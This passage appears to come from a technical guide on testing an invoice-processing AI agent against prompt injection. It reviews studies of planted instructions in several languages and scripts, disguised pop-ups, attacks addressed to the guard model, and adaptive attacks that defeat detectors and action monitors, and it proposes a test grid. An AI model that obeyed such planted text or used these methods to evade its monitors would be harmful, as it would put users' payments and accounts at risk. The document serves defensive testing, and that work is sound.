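Mixtures like this are common on live websites. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, assembled 38,675 web pages with planted instructions, most of which a deployed browser agent had met between September 2025 and September 2026. They recorded the language of the page and the language of the instruction separately. In 24.4% of cases the two had no language in common, and the usual mismatch was an English instruction on a page in another language. These are the counts for English and the wholesaler's four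 invoice languages (a page in two languages counts under both):

| Language | Pages | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| English | 29,999 | 34,457 |
| German | 653 | 350 |
| Polish | 378 | 152 |
| Arabic | 430 | 68 |
| Japanese | 840 | 85 |

An English instruction on a foreign-language invoice is therefore the first combination to test. But the counts may understate attacks in other languages. A language-model classifier and text patterns selected the candidate pages, and if they work less well outside English, they would have missed some instructions.

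A model can be fluent in a language and still fail to read its script, the set of characters used to write it, in an image. When an email arrives as text, the model receives every Arabic character exactly as the sender typed it. In a scan, the vision encoder has to recognise the letters by shape, and Arabic letters join up, change form according to their place in the word, and run from right to left. Many Japanese characters have a dozen strokes in a small square, so shrinking the image can blur them while Latin letters of the same height stay clear.

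### Models that look safe because they cannot read

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence that a model can seem safe because it failed to read the text. The study measures jailbreaks rather than injection, so the user either sends a harmful request or asks the model to follow one written in an image.

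The researchers prepared 1,680 harmful questions from an English benchmark in 12 languages: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Urdu. They had several language models translate each question, checked the meaning by translating the results back into English, and had native or proficient speakers choose the final wording. They sent each question both as text alongside a black image and as harmless text alongside an image showing the harmful words in the language's own script. GPT-4.1 Nano judged whether each reply gave harmful help. Meaningless or repetitive replies counted as safe.

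Malik and colleagues compared the open models PALO, PARROT and Qwen3-VL. PALO covers ten languages and PARROT covers six. Both learned most of their languages late in training, from translated examples of instructions about images. Qwen3-VL builds on a strongly multilingual language model, and its developers added multilingual images and text at several stages of training.

When the request came as text, PALO and PARROT gave harmful help in 24% to 33% of cases in widely used languages such as English, Spanish, French and Chinese. PALO's rate was 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu. The gap was wider for writing in images. PALO gave harmful replies to English writing in up to 35% of cases and PARROT in up to 39%, while PALO's rates for Bengali, Hindi and Urdu writing were between zero and 4%.

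PALO's harmful replies fell in those last figures because it hadn't grasped what the images asked for. If it had understood the requests and turned them down, its refusals would have risen as its harmful replies fell, but its refusal rate for writing in non-English scripts was close to zero. Instead, it described things that weren't in the picture or produced incoherent text, which Malik and colleagues call "safety-by-failure". A buyer who saw only the figures for harmful replies could wrongly conclude that PALO is safest in South Asian languages.

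Two further results fit that explanation. When the researchers left the foreign writing in the image but asked the accompanying question in English, harmful replies became more common in several languages, so some of the apparent safety had come from the models' poor grasp of the innocent question. They also attacked PALO with images whose pixels they had tuned to provoke abuse, which doesn't require the model to read any writing. PALO then gave unsafe replies at substantial rates in Urdu and Bengali too.

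Qwen3-VL showed the opposite pattern. When requests were sent as text, it gave harmful replies least often in English (3%) and most often in Hindi (13%) and Bengali (16%), where PALO had looked safe. When requests were written in images, its rate of harmful replies ranged from 5% to 16% and did not drop sharply for unfamiliar scripts, and it refused 4% to 21% of the requests. Malik and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-VL reads the writing, so its rates show real gaps in its safety training.

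That conclusion is probably right for text requests but less certain for images. Even adding Qwen3-VL's highest refusal rate to its highest rate of harmful replies leaves at least 63% of its replies in neither group. Some of those may have come from the model misreading the writing, but the study had no transcription test to check this. Qwen3-VL also has a different underlying language model from the other two, so the comparison can't prove that the timing of the multilingual training made the difference.

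Tests of invoice agents can mislead testers in the same way. An agent that can't read Urdu will pass any test of Urdu instructions until an update enables it to read Urdu. The percentages above, however, don't predict how often an invoice agent would obey a planted command.

### One language in three scripts

Punjabi can be used to test how much of a model's ability depends on script alone. People in India mostly write it in Gurmukhi, people in Pakistan use Shahmukhi, a form of the Perso-Arabic script, and many Punjabi speakers abroad and online use Latin letters. For *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'*, Singh, Pawar and Reddiboina (2026) wrote 375 multiple-choice questions about pictures, each with the same meaning in all three scripts, and tested ten models on them. Their benchmark, PuMVR, measures accuracy and contains no attacks.

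The gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst scripts ranged from about 4 percentage points for Qwen2-VL-72B to 16 for Llama 3.2 11B. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the questions correctly in Gurmukhi, but only 78.1% correctly in all three scripts. On average, accuracy was 7.7 points lower in Shahmukhi than in Gurmukhi.

The vision encoder can't explain all of the gap between scripts, because the models received most of the questions as text. When Singh and colleagues removed the pictures, GPT-4o scored 74.1% in Gurmukhi and 69.9% in Shahmukhi. Adding the pictures raised both scores by 16.8 points, so the gap stayed at 4.2 points. Testers can therefore expect differences between scripts in the text of emails as well as in scans.

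In the part of the experiment closest to the invoice agent's work, the researchers put writing inside pictures and varied its script and the script of the question independently, which gave nine combinations. When the picture contained Gurmukhi writing, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 11B varied by 55 points depending on the script of the question, and that of Qwen2-VL-7B by 50. The accuracy of the four commercial models varied by no more than 20 points. All ten models have newer successors, but the result is still a reason to include the clerk's own wording in the test, because the same page can yield different information when the request is in a different script.

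An attacker can choose the script that the model reads best. Serbian has a Cyrillic and a Latin alphabet, and Arabic speakers often type their language in Latin letters. If the wholesaler tests only the script its suppliers normally use, it may miss an attack that works in another.

### Planted instructions in other languages

The closest direct test of image-borne instructions in several languages involves street scenes and a small vehicle, not screens. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, printed instructions on ordinary objects such as bags and posters and placed them in view of a camera, in simulators and in real rooms and roads. The models had to answer questions about the scene, plan a task or navigate. An attack succeeded if the model's reply contained a target word from the printed instruction. These are the success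 rates by language, in per cent:

| Model attacked | English | French | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 87 | 88 | 88 |
| Gemini Pro (early version) | 98 | 78 | 72 | 58 |
| Gemini Flash (early version) | 93 | 73 | 67 | 57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85 | 33 | 26 | 23 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98 | 24 | 23 | 19 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 92 | 18 | 15 | 12 |

English instructions worked best on every model. Ling and colleagues attribute this to the dominance of English in training data. Unfamiliar letter shapes can't be the main reason, since French and Spanish use almost the same alphabet as English and yet did nearly as badly as Chinese against GPT-4 Turbo. The counting method may have exaggerated the gap, because a model that followed a French instruction but replied in English might not have used the French target word.

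The models date from 2024, and the newest OpenAI model among them, GPT-4o, was almost as easy to attack in Chinese as in English. If this trend continued, later models may be no harder to attack in other languages than in English. The table can't show whether that happened, and a search found no similar test on agents that read screens. *MIRAGE*, the phone benchmark mentioned earlier, covers ten mainly English-language apps and lists other languages as an open question.

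There is also little research on planted text outside images. *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (Madhusudhanan, 2026) tested one model, Sarvam-105B, on eight invented scenarios in English, Tamil and Tanglish, an informal mixture of the two. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 16 cases in English, 1 of 16 in Tamil and 5 of 15 in Tanglish. Madhusudhanan warns that these numbers are too small to compare languages, so they don't show that Tamil is safer.

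Another result from the same experiment shows why the warning is sound. In the first four scenarios, attacks succeeded in 5 of 12 cases when the model answered directly and in 1 of 11 when it reasoned first. In four new scenarios, they succeeded in 2 of 12 cases when it answered directly and in 3 of 12 when it reasoned first. A company that had tested only the first four scenarios might have switched on reasoning as a defence.

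### Detectors and translated attacks

A detector that works on English attacks can lose accuracy on the same attacks when they are translated. Both methods described here examine text, so using them on screenshots or scans would require running OCR first. If the OCR program reads a script poorly, its errors would add to the detector's own.

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tried to detect attacks in other languages without collecting examples in those languages. They converted 13,811 unsafe English prompts into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Their detector embeds each new prompt and flags it if it is close enough to any entry in this "codebook". The embedding model is multilingual, so a Russian translation of a known attack should land near the English original.

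The researchers used two translation programs to translate four sets of prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The table gives the share of unsafe prompts that the detector caught with its false alarm rate held at or below 1%. Ranges span the results from the two programs.

| Unsafe prompts | English | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the codebook | 25.6% | 22.2% | 21.6–22.8% | 20.1–21.1% |
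| Standard attack templates | 91.9% | 82.9–85.3% | 80.1–87.7% | 78.5–82.3% |
| JailbreakBench, varied harmful requests | 23.0% | 14–18% | 17–21% | 17–21% |
| Aegis, varied unsafe content | 3.3% | 5.2–5.8% | 4.5–5.3% | 6.1–6.4% |

The detector scored 4 to 13 points lower on translated versions of the standard templates. Its score fell much further when the content varied, including in English. The choice of embedding model also matters. An alternative model, multilingual-e5-large, caught 24.4% of the English prompts in the first set but only 4.8% in one Chinese translation of the set.

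A detector may catch more unsafe prompts in one language only because it flags more of everything in that language. In a separate analysis of codebook size, Alanova and colleagues found that the full codebook caught 98% of the unsafe English prompts in the first set but also flagged 80% of the harmless ones. For one Arabic translation, the figures were 70% and 29%. A company should therefore measure false alarms on ordinary invoices in each language before it compares catch rates. Most of these prompts were jailbreaks that a user would type, so results could be worse for a sentence buried in an invoice.

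In *MIPIAD*, Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026) trained a detector for injected instructions in English and Bangla (also called Bengali). Its best version combines a small language model with statistics on short runs of characters, and it reached an F1 score of 0.92 over both languages. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The scores for the two languages differed by about 0.05.

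Those figures are inflated because attacks greatly outnumbered harmless items in the test. An English-only detector that flagged everything still scored 0.83. It also scored almost perfectly on parity between English and Bangla, because it was equally useless in both. The published precision and recall of the best version imply that it flagged about 11% of harmless items, which is far too many for a company that processes hundreds of invoices a day.

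Muhtadi and Tazwar then measured how the detector affected attacks on seven language models that read the documents. When the detector raised an alarm, the software added a security notice to the model's prompt. A majority vote of language models judged whether attacks succeeded. Averaged over the seven models, the attack success rate fell from 31.1% to 21.2% in English and from 26.0% to 20.2% in Bangla. The benefit was very uneven for Qwen3.5-9B, whose rate fell from 41% to 11% in English but only from 45% to 33% in Bangla.

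Muhtadi and Tazwar generated their attacks from templates and machine-translated them. Machine translation can leave patterns that make an attack easier to detect, or garble the instruction so that the model doesn't follow it. Either effect would make the Bangla results look better than they would be against attackers who write Bangla well.

### Why a low rate can hide a high risk

A rough formula separates the two reasons for a low attack success rate:

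hijack rate ≈ chance of reading × chance of obeying once read

In a hypothetical test with two languages, A and B, an agent reads nearly everything in language A and usually ignores commands in it. The agent can seldom read the words in language B, but it often obeys the commands it can read.

| | Read | Obeyed once read | Hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Language B, today | 20% | 40% | 8% |
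| Language B, with better reading | 95% | 40% | 38% |

Today B looks slightly safer than A. If the vendor then releases a model that reads B as well as A, the hijack rate for B rises to 38%, even though the model is no more likely than before to follow an instruction it has read. The vendor could truthfully describe the release as an improvement in document reading. A sharper scanner, larger type or a zoom function could also produce part of this increase without any change of model.

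The average success rate across languages would be misleading, because the attacker chooses the language. Before the update, a sensible attacker writes in A and succeeds 9.5% of the time, even on invoices in B. After the update, the attacker writes in B and can put the sentence on a German or Polish invoice just as easily, so the wholesaler is exposed to attacks in B even if it has never bought anything from a country where people speak B.

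The formula is only approximate. Some models follow a command that they fail to transcribe when asked, so a transcription test can underestimate the chance that a model reads a command and overestimate the chance that it follows a command it has read. The tester should keep the directly measured hijack rate as the main result and use the other two figures to explain it.

### A test grid for the invoice agent

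Suppose the clerks write their requests in English. A workable first grid combines each of the four invoice languages with three choices of planted text:

| Invoice | Planted text in the same language | Planted text in English | Planted text in a different script |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | German | English | Arabic |
| Polish | Polish | English | Japanese |
| Arabic | Arabic | English | Arabic in Latin letters |
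| Japanese | Japanese | English | Japanese in Latin letters |

Each of the 12 cells should contain many different invoices and several wordings of the planted instruction. A hundred runs on a single page would show only how the agent's behaviour varies on that page. The instruction could be to skip the check on new bank details. The tests could run in a copy of the payment system where no money moves. An attack counts as successful if the agent tries to enter the payment without the check.

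People who know the language well should write or correct the planted text, and someone should check every finished page. Software that draws Arabic badly may separate letters that should join or put them in the wrong order. The agent would then ignore the sentence because it was garbled, which wouldn't protect the company from a real supplier whose document printed the text correctly.

For each cell, the tester needs three further measurements:

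- The share of planted sentences the agent can transcribe at the size and resolution of the live system.
- The share of clean invoices in that language that the agent enters correctly.
- The share of cases in which the agent carries out the same instruction when it comes from the clerk.

The last one is borrowed from Madhusudhanan, whose model followed such an instruction from a trusted source in 23 of 24 cases. If the agent can't follow the clerk's instruction in Japanese, its failure to follow the attacker's is little evidence of safety. A cell with no successful attacks and poor transcription should be reported as "not established", never as a pass.

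The grid keeps the language of the request the same throughout, but Malik and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both found that this language matters. Testing every request language in every cell would multiply the work, so the wholesaler can start with the cells where attacks succeed most often, or where the agent reads well, and repeat those in each language its clerks use. It should add a few runs with languages not used in its trade, including any that a new model's vendor advertises as newly supported. The text layer of PDFs and the bodies of emails need their own runs, because models often follow instructions in text more readily than instructions in images.

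The number of runs determines what a clean result means. If the agent resists all 100 attacks in a cell, the highest true success rate p that remains plausible at the usual 95% level solves

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3%. An attack that works three times in a hundred would still produce a spotless test about once in twenty attempts. For a statement that holds for all 12 cells together at the same level of confidence, the limit rises to about 5% per cell. That already takes 1,200 attack runs. Getting the limit for a single cell down to 1% would take about 300 clean runs in that cell.

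Public collections have too few examples to test detectors reliably in less-represented languages. Chen and colleagues' test split of BrowseSafe++ has 8,350 instructions in English, 92 in German, 27 in Polish, 17 in Japanese and 16 in Arabic. A detector that caught all 17 Japanese instructions could still miss about one in six in wider use.

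## Choosing and testing a detector

The wholesaler can add a detector if its tests show that the agent obeys some planted text. One kind classifies what is on the screen before the agent acts on it, and another compares the agent's next action with the clerk's request. A simpler option is to put a warning in the agent's own prompt. Several of these defences stop nearly every attack that openly states what the attacker wants. They do much worse against a pop-up that looks like an ordinary sign-in notice, and a detector trained to catch such pop-ups can block a large share of the genuine ones.

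### Detectors that examine the screen

SnapGuard, which Du and colleagues designed for agents that receive only screenshots, makes two checks and needs no large model. The image check measures how much the level of detail varies across the picture. At each pixel of a screenshot x, it calculates the gradient ∇x, the rate at which brightness changes around that pixel. It then takes the variance of the gradient's size over the whole image, where E stands for the average:

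φ(x) = E[‖∇x‖²] − (E[‖∇x‖])²

A busy web page mixes sharp edges with smooth areas and gets a high score. Du and colleagues observed lower scores on pages with injected content, so SnapGuard flags any screenshot that scores below a threshold. They set the threshold so that this check would flag at most 5% of harmless images.

The text check runs OCR on the screenshot twice, once unchanged and once with near-white areas inverted so that pale writing stands out. It then searches for invitations to click, requests for a password, offers of a link and instructions to override earlier ones. A reviewer can trace each alarm to the phrase that caused it.

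SnapGuard caught an average of 66% of malicious images across eight kinds of attack. It flagged 4% of harmless pictures taken from web pages, but 14% of harmless full screenshots. On the same images, GPT-4o caught 55% of the attacks with almost no false alarms, but it took 14.5 seconds per image, compared with 1.8 for SnapGuard.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, trained a small vision-language model to detect injections. The model takes the user's request, the screenshot and the page's code, and reports whether the page is malicious, where the injection is and what the attacker wants. The training set has 177,585 examples from 709 web addresses and ten imitation platforms. About half the examples are harmless, including ordinary notices and messages in the same positions as the attacks, so that the model doesn't learn to treat every pop-up as hostile.

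A guard also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can address instructions to the guard itself. Cao and colleagues tested WARD against such attacks by adding text addressed to the guard to both the screenshot and the code in VPI-Bench cases. The larger version of WARD caught only 17% of these cases before it was trained on such attacks, and all of them afterward. In a final training stage, a language model kept writing new attacks, and WARD trained on those it missed.

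Both versions of WARD caught every attack in four benchmarks, including VPI-Bench and WASP, that were not in the training data. During harmless tasks on imitation websites, they flagged about 0.25% of 7,605 steps. When an attacker had ten attempts at each case, attacks got past the finished versions in at most 5.6% of cases. The VPI-Bench result is not fully independent evidence, because the same researcher led both WARD and VPI-Bench.

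Many other detectors depend on the attack containing an explicit instruction. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 detectors on attacks against web agents. One was PromptArmor, which uses GPT-4o to check whether a piece of text contains a malicious instruction. In attacks that add hostile elements to a page's code, it caught 92% of the texts with an explicit instruction and none of those without one. Screenshots sometimes reveal attacks that are hard to detect from text alone. The text detectors missed nearly all the pop-ups, while GPT-4o flagged 75% of them when given the screenshot.

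A detector's published results also depend heavily on how the researchers set it up. Du and colleagues retested Embedding-I, a simple image classifier, on the WAInjectBench images. It caught 71% of the attacks based on invisible pixel changes and flagged 30% of harmless screenshots. When Liu and colleagues tested it, it caught 2% of those attacks and flagged 0.1% of harmless screenshots. The two teams probably used different thresholds, and a buyer who saw only one of these results would misjudge the detector.

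Large general models raise too many false alarms to serve as detectors without further work. In BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues asked 16 models to classify web pages supplied as text. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate general model, flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5% but missed more attacks. The team also trained a small detector on pairs of pages that were identical except for the injection, and it did better than any of these models. Its screenshot version flagged 6.1% of harmless pages, compared with 28% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the best of the four general models they tried on screenshots.

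The same experiment shows why a separate check can help even if it uses the same model as the agent. Chen and colleagues also had 15 of the models carry out a user's task on the attacked pages. In 74% of cases where a model followed the planted instruction, it had flagged the same page when asked only to classify it. Some of the weaker models flagged most pages, attacked or not, which inflates the figure. But Claude Opus 5.5, which seldom raises false alarms, flagged the page when classifying it and still followed the injection when doing the task on 16% of pages.

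### Guards that check the next action

In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe a guard called DeAction that examines each click or keystroke before the computer carries it out. They call an action aligned if it serves the user's request and no other instruction, has no unauthorised consequences, and could plausibly help to complete the task. An aligned action can still be clumsy or fail.

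DeAction starts with a quick check, in which a language model approves actions that the task obviously requires, such as opening the email program to send an email. Any other action gets a longer analysis. The model looks for planted instructions in the screenshot, works out what the action would do, predicts the consequences and compares them with the user's request. If the model rejects the action, it gives a reason and the agent proposes a different one, up to three times. A written summary of earlier steps replaces the old screenshots, which saves time and, in the team's tests, improved accuracy.

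Ning and colleagues tested DeAction against injection attacks from RedTeamCUA and on harmless tasks from OSWorld. They counted an attack as successful if the agent completed the harmful goal.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, without → with DeAction | Harmless tasks completed, without → with DeAction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% → 6% | 42.9% → 40.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42% → 4% | 26.0% → 30.7% |
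| OpenCUA-72B | 32% → 2% | 39.0% → 39.6% |

The DeAction guard took an average of 7.2 seconds of each 28.1-second step. It flagged 16% of steps, and in 78% of those the agent then proposed an acceptable action. The quick check sometimes missed well-disguised instructions, and the model sometimes wrongly predicted what a click at a given point on the screen would do. The attacks were not tailored to DeAction.

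An action guard works best when the user's request is narrow. The clerk asks the agent to enter every invoice in a folder, so entering a payment always fits the task, even if an attacker chose the account number. DeAction would have a better chance of stopping the agent from forwarding emails or changing a password, because neither is part of entering invoices.

### Warnings and examples in the prompt

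An operator can add a warning to the system prompt in minutes, and it costs almost nothing to run. VPI-Bench, WASP and the pop-up study described earlier each tested a warning that told the agent to disregard injections, ignore pop-ups or reject instructions that conflict with the user's. The warnings gave little or no protection in VPI-Bench and the pop-up study. When Ning and colleagues added one to OpenCUA-72B's prompt, the attack success rate fell from 32% to 24%.

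In-Context Defense uses examples instead of a warning. The operator adds a few worked cases in which an agent checks the page for anything suspicious before planning its next action. Its developers reported fewer successful attacks through pop-ups and hidden page elements. Examples can be more specific than a warning, but both rely on the model that the attacker is trying to mislead. If the model disregards either, nothing else blocks the action.

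### Pop-ups that look harmless

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tests all three kinds of defence on a harder benchmark, AdaptiveVPI. Each of its 360 pages shows a pop-up over a screenshot of one of ten real websites. The pop-up looks like a check that the visitor is human, a sign-in notice or a request for permission. Its visible words don't reveal the attacker's aim, and the destination of its button appears only in the page's code. The button starts a download or opens a false sign-in or permission page. Half the pages are for computer-use agents and half for browser-use agents.

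Zhang and colleagues measured how far each attack got:

- Diversion means that the agent reached the attacker's page.
- Engagement means that the agent clicked, typed or took some other action on that page.
- Compromise means that the agent requested the file, typed into the sign-in form or granted the permission before the defence intervened.

Clicking the pop-up starts the download, with no attacker's page to visit, so a download counts as a compromise but not as engagement. The overall compromise rate can therefore be higher than the engagement rate.

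The researchers first ran fixed pages, written without any particular defence in mind. They then gave an adaptive attacker a description of each defence and up to ten attempts per page. The attacker had no access to the defence's code or weights. The table gives the compromise rate over 540 runs for each defence and type of agent, in per cent:

| Defence | Browser-use, fixed → adaptive | Computer-use, fixed → adaptive |
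|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | 92.0 |
| WARD, smaller version | 88.7 → 95.4 | 92.0 → 96.3 |
| WARD, larger version | 87.0 → 92.0 | 91.5 → 96.1 |
| SnapGuard | 15.9 → 80.6 | 24.3 → 78.3 |
| DeAction | 70.4 → 74.1 | 60.9 → 88.3 |
| VPI-Bench's warning | 89.4 → 96.7 | 96.5 → 99.1 |
| The pop-up study's warning | 91.9 → 94.8 | 98.7 → 99.3 |
| WASP's warning | 93.7 → 97.4 | 97.2 → 98.7 |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9 → 95.2 | 36.9 → 69.8 |

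Across the defences tested, including three simple detectors from WAInjectBench, the compromise rate under adaptive attack averaged 92.0% for browser-use agents and 91.9% for computer-use agents. These averages are high mainly because most of the defences had already failed on the fixed pages, not because the attacks adapted. The WAInjectBench detectors flagged none of the fixed pages. WARD, which had caught every attack in four other benchmarks, made almost no difference here.

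SnapGuard was the exception, but largely by accident, because nearly all its alarms came from its image check reacting to the blank borders around the browser-use agent's screenshots. After the attacker adapted, diversion rose from 26.7% to 90.0%, engagement from 10.6% to 84.4% and compromise from 15.9% to 80.6%.

Measuring each stage also shows at which stage a defence stops an attack. With SnapGuard in place, the fixed pages diverted the computer-use agent in 76.7% of the sign-in and permission runs, but the agent never acted on the attacker's page, which was so sparse that it triggered the image check. Every compromise came from the downloads, which need only one click.

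The defences held up best only against particular attack goals. Under adaptive attack, DeAction kept the browser-use agent's compromise rate to 43.3% on permission pages, because granting a permission has little to do with a task such as finding a cheap television. In-Context Defense kept the computer-use agent's rate to 46.7% on sign-in pages, because its examples show an agent refusing to enter a password. An operator could write examples for the actions it fears most, but should expect less protection against others.

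Changing the agent's model gave little protection. Zhang and colleagues tried the pages that had worked against their main agent, unchanged, on Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B behind the same defences. The compromise rate exceeded 80% for every combination of model and defence. An attacker who can't test attacks on a company's own agent may therefore be able to develop them on another one.

The choice of models limits how far these results apply to current commercial agents. The main agent was Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that also wrote the attacker's revisions and replaced the much stronger GPT-5.1 as DeAction's judge. A larger agent might have closed more of the pop-ups, and a better judge might have blocked more clicks.

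To test the detectors and DeAction, the researchers replayed runs recorded without a defence and cut each one off at the first alarm. This shows whether the alarm would have come in time, but not what the agent would have done next, because DeAction had no chance to steer it back to the task. The sign-in measure counts any typing in the form, even if the agent didn't enter a real password. Because the destinations were local placeholders, the test can't show whether checking a link's reputation would have helped.

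Larger models resist injected instructions better, but not reliably. In BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts per task. The original injections succeeded in at most 4% of tasks against any of the seven agents. After adaptation, attacks succeeded in 30.7% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and 65.2% against GPT-5.5. For attacks that required the agent to change something, such as a setting or a file, rather than just give a wrong answer, the rates were 7.9% and 28.5%. These changes matter most for the invoice agent.

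In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used automated searches and human testers to get past 12 defences against text-based jailbreaks and prompt injection. Those defences had also looked strong against fixed attacks.

### Openly worded attacks and retraining

The existing detectors are still useful. Zhang and colleagues ran the same defences against VPI-Bench's pop-ups, which state the malicious task openly. Without a defence, the browser-use agent attempted the task in 98.8% of runs and completed it in 35.1%. WARD, SnapGuard and DeAction each cut both rates to zero. For the computer-use agent, the test used 52 pages with a download button. WARD and In-Context Defense cut the compromise rate from 82.7% to zero, while SnapGuard cut it to 17.3% and DeAction to 32.7%.

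Openly worded attacks may also be the most common kind. In BrowseSafe++, where most injections come from live websites, 96% of the attacks are openly worded. The true share is probably lower, because the team's method of selecting pages would tend to miss disguised attacks. Still, a detector that removes the openly worded ones makes attackers do more work.

Retraining a detector on disguised pop-ups can stop the attacks but also cause many false alarms. Zhang and colleagues trained the larger version of WARD on their attack pages, which reduced the compromise rate to 0% for both types of agent. They then replaced the instructions in the pop-ups with legitimate notices and removed the malicious destinations. The retrained detector flagged 38.9% of these harmless pop-ups for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser-use agent, while the original WARD had flagged 1.1%. On harmless versions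 of VPI-Bench's pop-ups, the false-alarm rate rose from zero to more than 40%.

The retrained detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. This is hard to avoid with screenshots because a genuine sign-in notice and a false one can look identical. WARD also receives the page's code, but even after retraining it evidently hadn't learned to tell them apart by their destination. The 0% also calls for some caution because Zhang and colleagues report no separate set of test pages and no new round of adaptive attacks on the retrained version.

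### How many alarms are real

A detector's false alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing how rare attacks are. Suppose the wholesaler's agent meets 10,000 pop-ups in a year and ten of them are attacks. A detector with a false alarm rate of 1.1% flags about 110 of the 9,990 harmless ones. If it also catches nine of the ten attacks, the clerk gets about 119 alarms, of which nine are real.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Total alarms | Share that are real |
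|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, 1.1% false alarms | 9 | 110 | 119 | 7.6% |
| Retrained WARD, computer-use | 10 | 3,886 | 3,896 | 0.26% |
| Retrained WARD, browser-use | 10 | 7,662 | 7,672 | 0.13% |

The detector in the top row is hypothetical. It has the original WARD's false alarm rate, but the original WARD missed nearly all of the disguised pop-ups. At two minutes per alarm, the clerk would spend four hours a year on the 119 alarms and 130 hours on the 3,896. Someone who finds one real attack in 390 alarms will soon approve them without looking.

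With r for the share of pop-ups that are hostile, T for the share of attacks the detector catches and F for its false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

rT / (rT + (1 − r)F)

When attacks are rare (r is small), the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false alarm rate, F. In this example, a detector that catches nine in ten attacks would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09% for half its alarms to be real.

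The formula also corrects figures from balanced benchmarks. In its most accurate configuration, DeAction was right about 90% of the actions it flagged, but 44% of the actions in that test were misaligned. The published figures imply that it flagged about 7% of the aligned actions. If only 1% of actions were misaligned, about 10% of the actions it flagged would be misaligned.

Chen and colleagues searched for real injections in about 603,000 pages that a deployed browser agent's classifier had flagged, plus a sample of pages with suspicious phrases. They removed duplicates, and three language models then judged that only 5.3% of the roughly 1.09 million pages contained a working injection. Even if all of those were among the flagged pages, only about one in ten of the classifier's alarms would have been real.

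False alarms also add up over a page or a task. WAInjectBench's combined text detector flagged 2.48% of harmless comments. Its pages held an average of 6.7 comments, and Liu and colleagues calculated that it would flag about 15.5% of whole pages:

1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.717 ≈ 0.155

By the same reasoning, a detector that flags 14% of harmless screenshots, as SnapGuard did, would interrupt 78% of ten-step tasks if its false alarms were independent. But successive screenshots of the same program look much alike, so the real figure would probably be lower, and a few programs would probably cause most of the interruptions.

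The harm a false alarm does depends on how the software responds. A high false alarm rate may be tolerable if the software only closes a pop-up that the agent didn't need, but blocking the page stops the agent's work. When Chen and colleagues put their detector in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the detector blocked 6.9% of harmless pages, and the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%.

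### A test for the wholesaler's detector

The wholesaler should begin with harmless screens from its own work: the inbox, the payment system, suppliers' websites and scanned invoices in every language it receives. The set should include many genuine pop-ups, such as expired sessions, cookie notices and requests to confirm a sign-in. In AdaptiveVPI, no detector raised an alarm on the 20 ordinary pages, half of which had a cookie banner, but a test that small can't rule out a false alarm rate of 14%. DeAction, with its weaker judge, raised alarms in 43 of 60 browser-use runs on the same pages. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the wholesaler would need to test about 3,000 different harmless screens without a single alarm.

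The company should use these screens to set the detector's final threshold before running any attacks. Otherwise it could choose whichever setting makes the attack results look best. It should also decide what happens after an alarm and count how many ordinary invoices the agent still enters correctly with the detector running.

The people who write the test attacks should know what the detector examines and how it decides, and see the result of each attempt. Even a small change in approach can matter. When Liu and colleagues rewrote forum attacks by hand to remove the explicit instructions, PromptArmor caught 36% of them, down from 70%. The test should include both disguised and open instructions, on pages that the vendor hasn't used for training. After each retraining, the testers have to adapt their attacks again, because the old ones measure only whether the detector has learned them.

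The number of attempts must be the same for every product under comparison. Chen and colleagues' test of their own detector shows how much it changes the answer. These are the shares of tasks in which an attack had succeeded against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite:

| Attempts allowed | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| 64 | 93.6% | 84.2% |

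A vendor could truthfully report a success rate of 1.4% or 84.2% for the same detector. The wholesaler should use the number that fits its exposure. Someone posing as a supplier could send 64 invoices over a few months if nobody investigates the failures.

Finally, the testers should record how far each attack gets. For the invoice agent, diversion could mean opening a page or form that the clerk's request didn't call for. Engagement would be typing or clicking there, and compromise would be entering a payment to the wrong account or skipping the check on new bank details. The testers should also run every attack without the detector. In AdaptiveVPI, about 15% of the browser-use runs on sign-in and permission pages stopped at the attacker's page with no defence in place, so testers could easily credit a detector with failures it didn't cause.

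An attack can succeed even when the agent completes the clerk's task correctly. In 182 of the 194 cases where an attack got past Chen and colleagues' detector and changed something, the agent also finished the user's legitimate task. The testers therefore have to check the payment system, the mailbox and the supplier records for unwanted changes after every run, even when every invoice went through correctly.

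## Tracking where each piece of text came from

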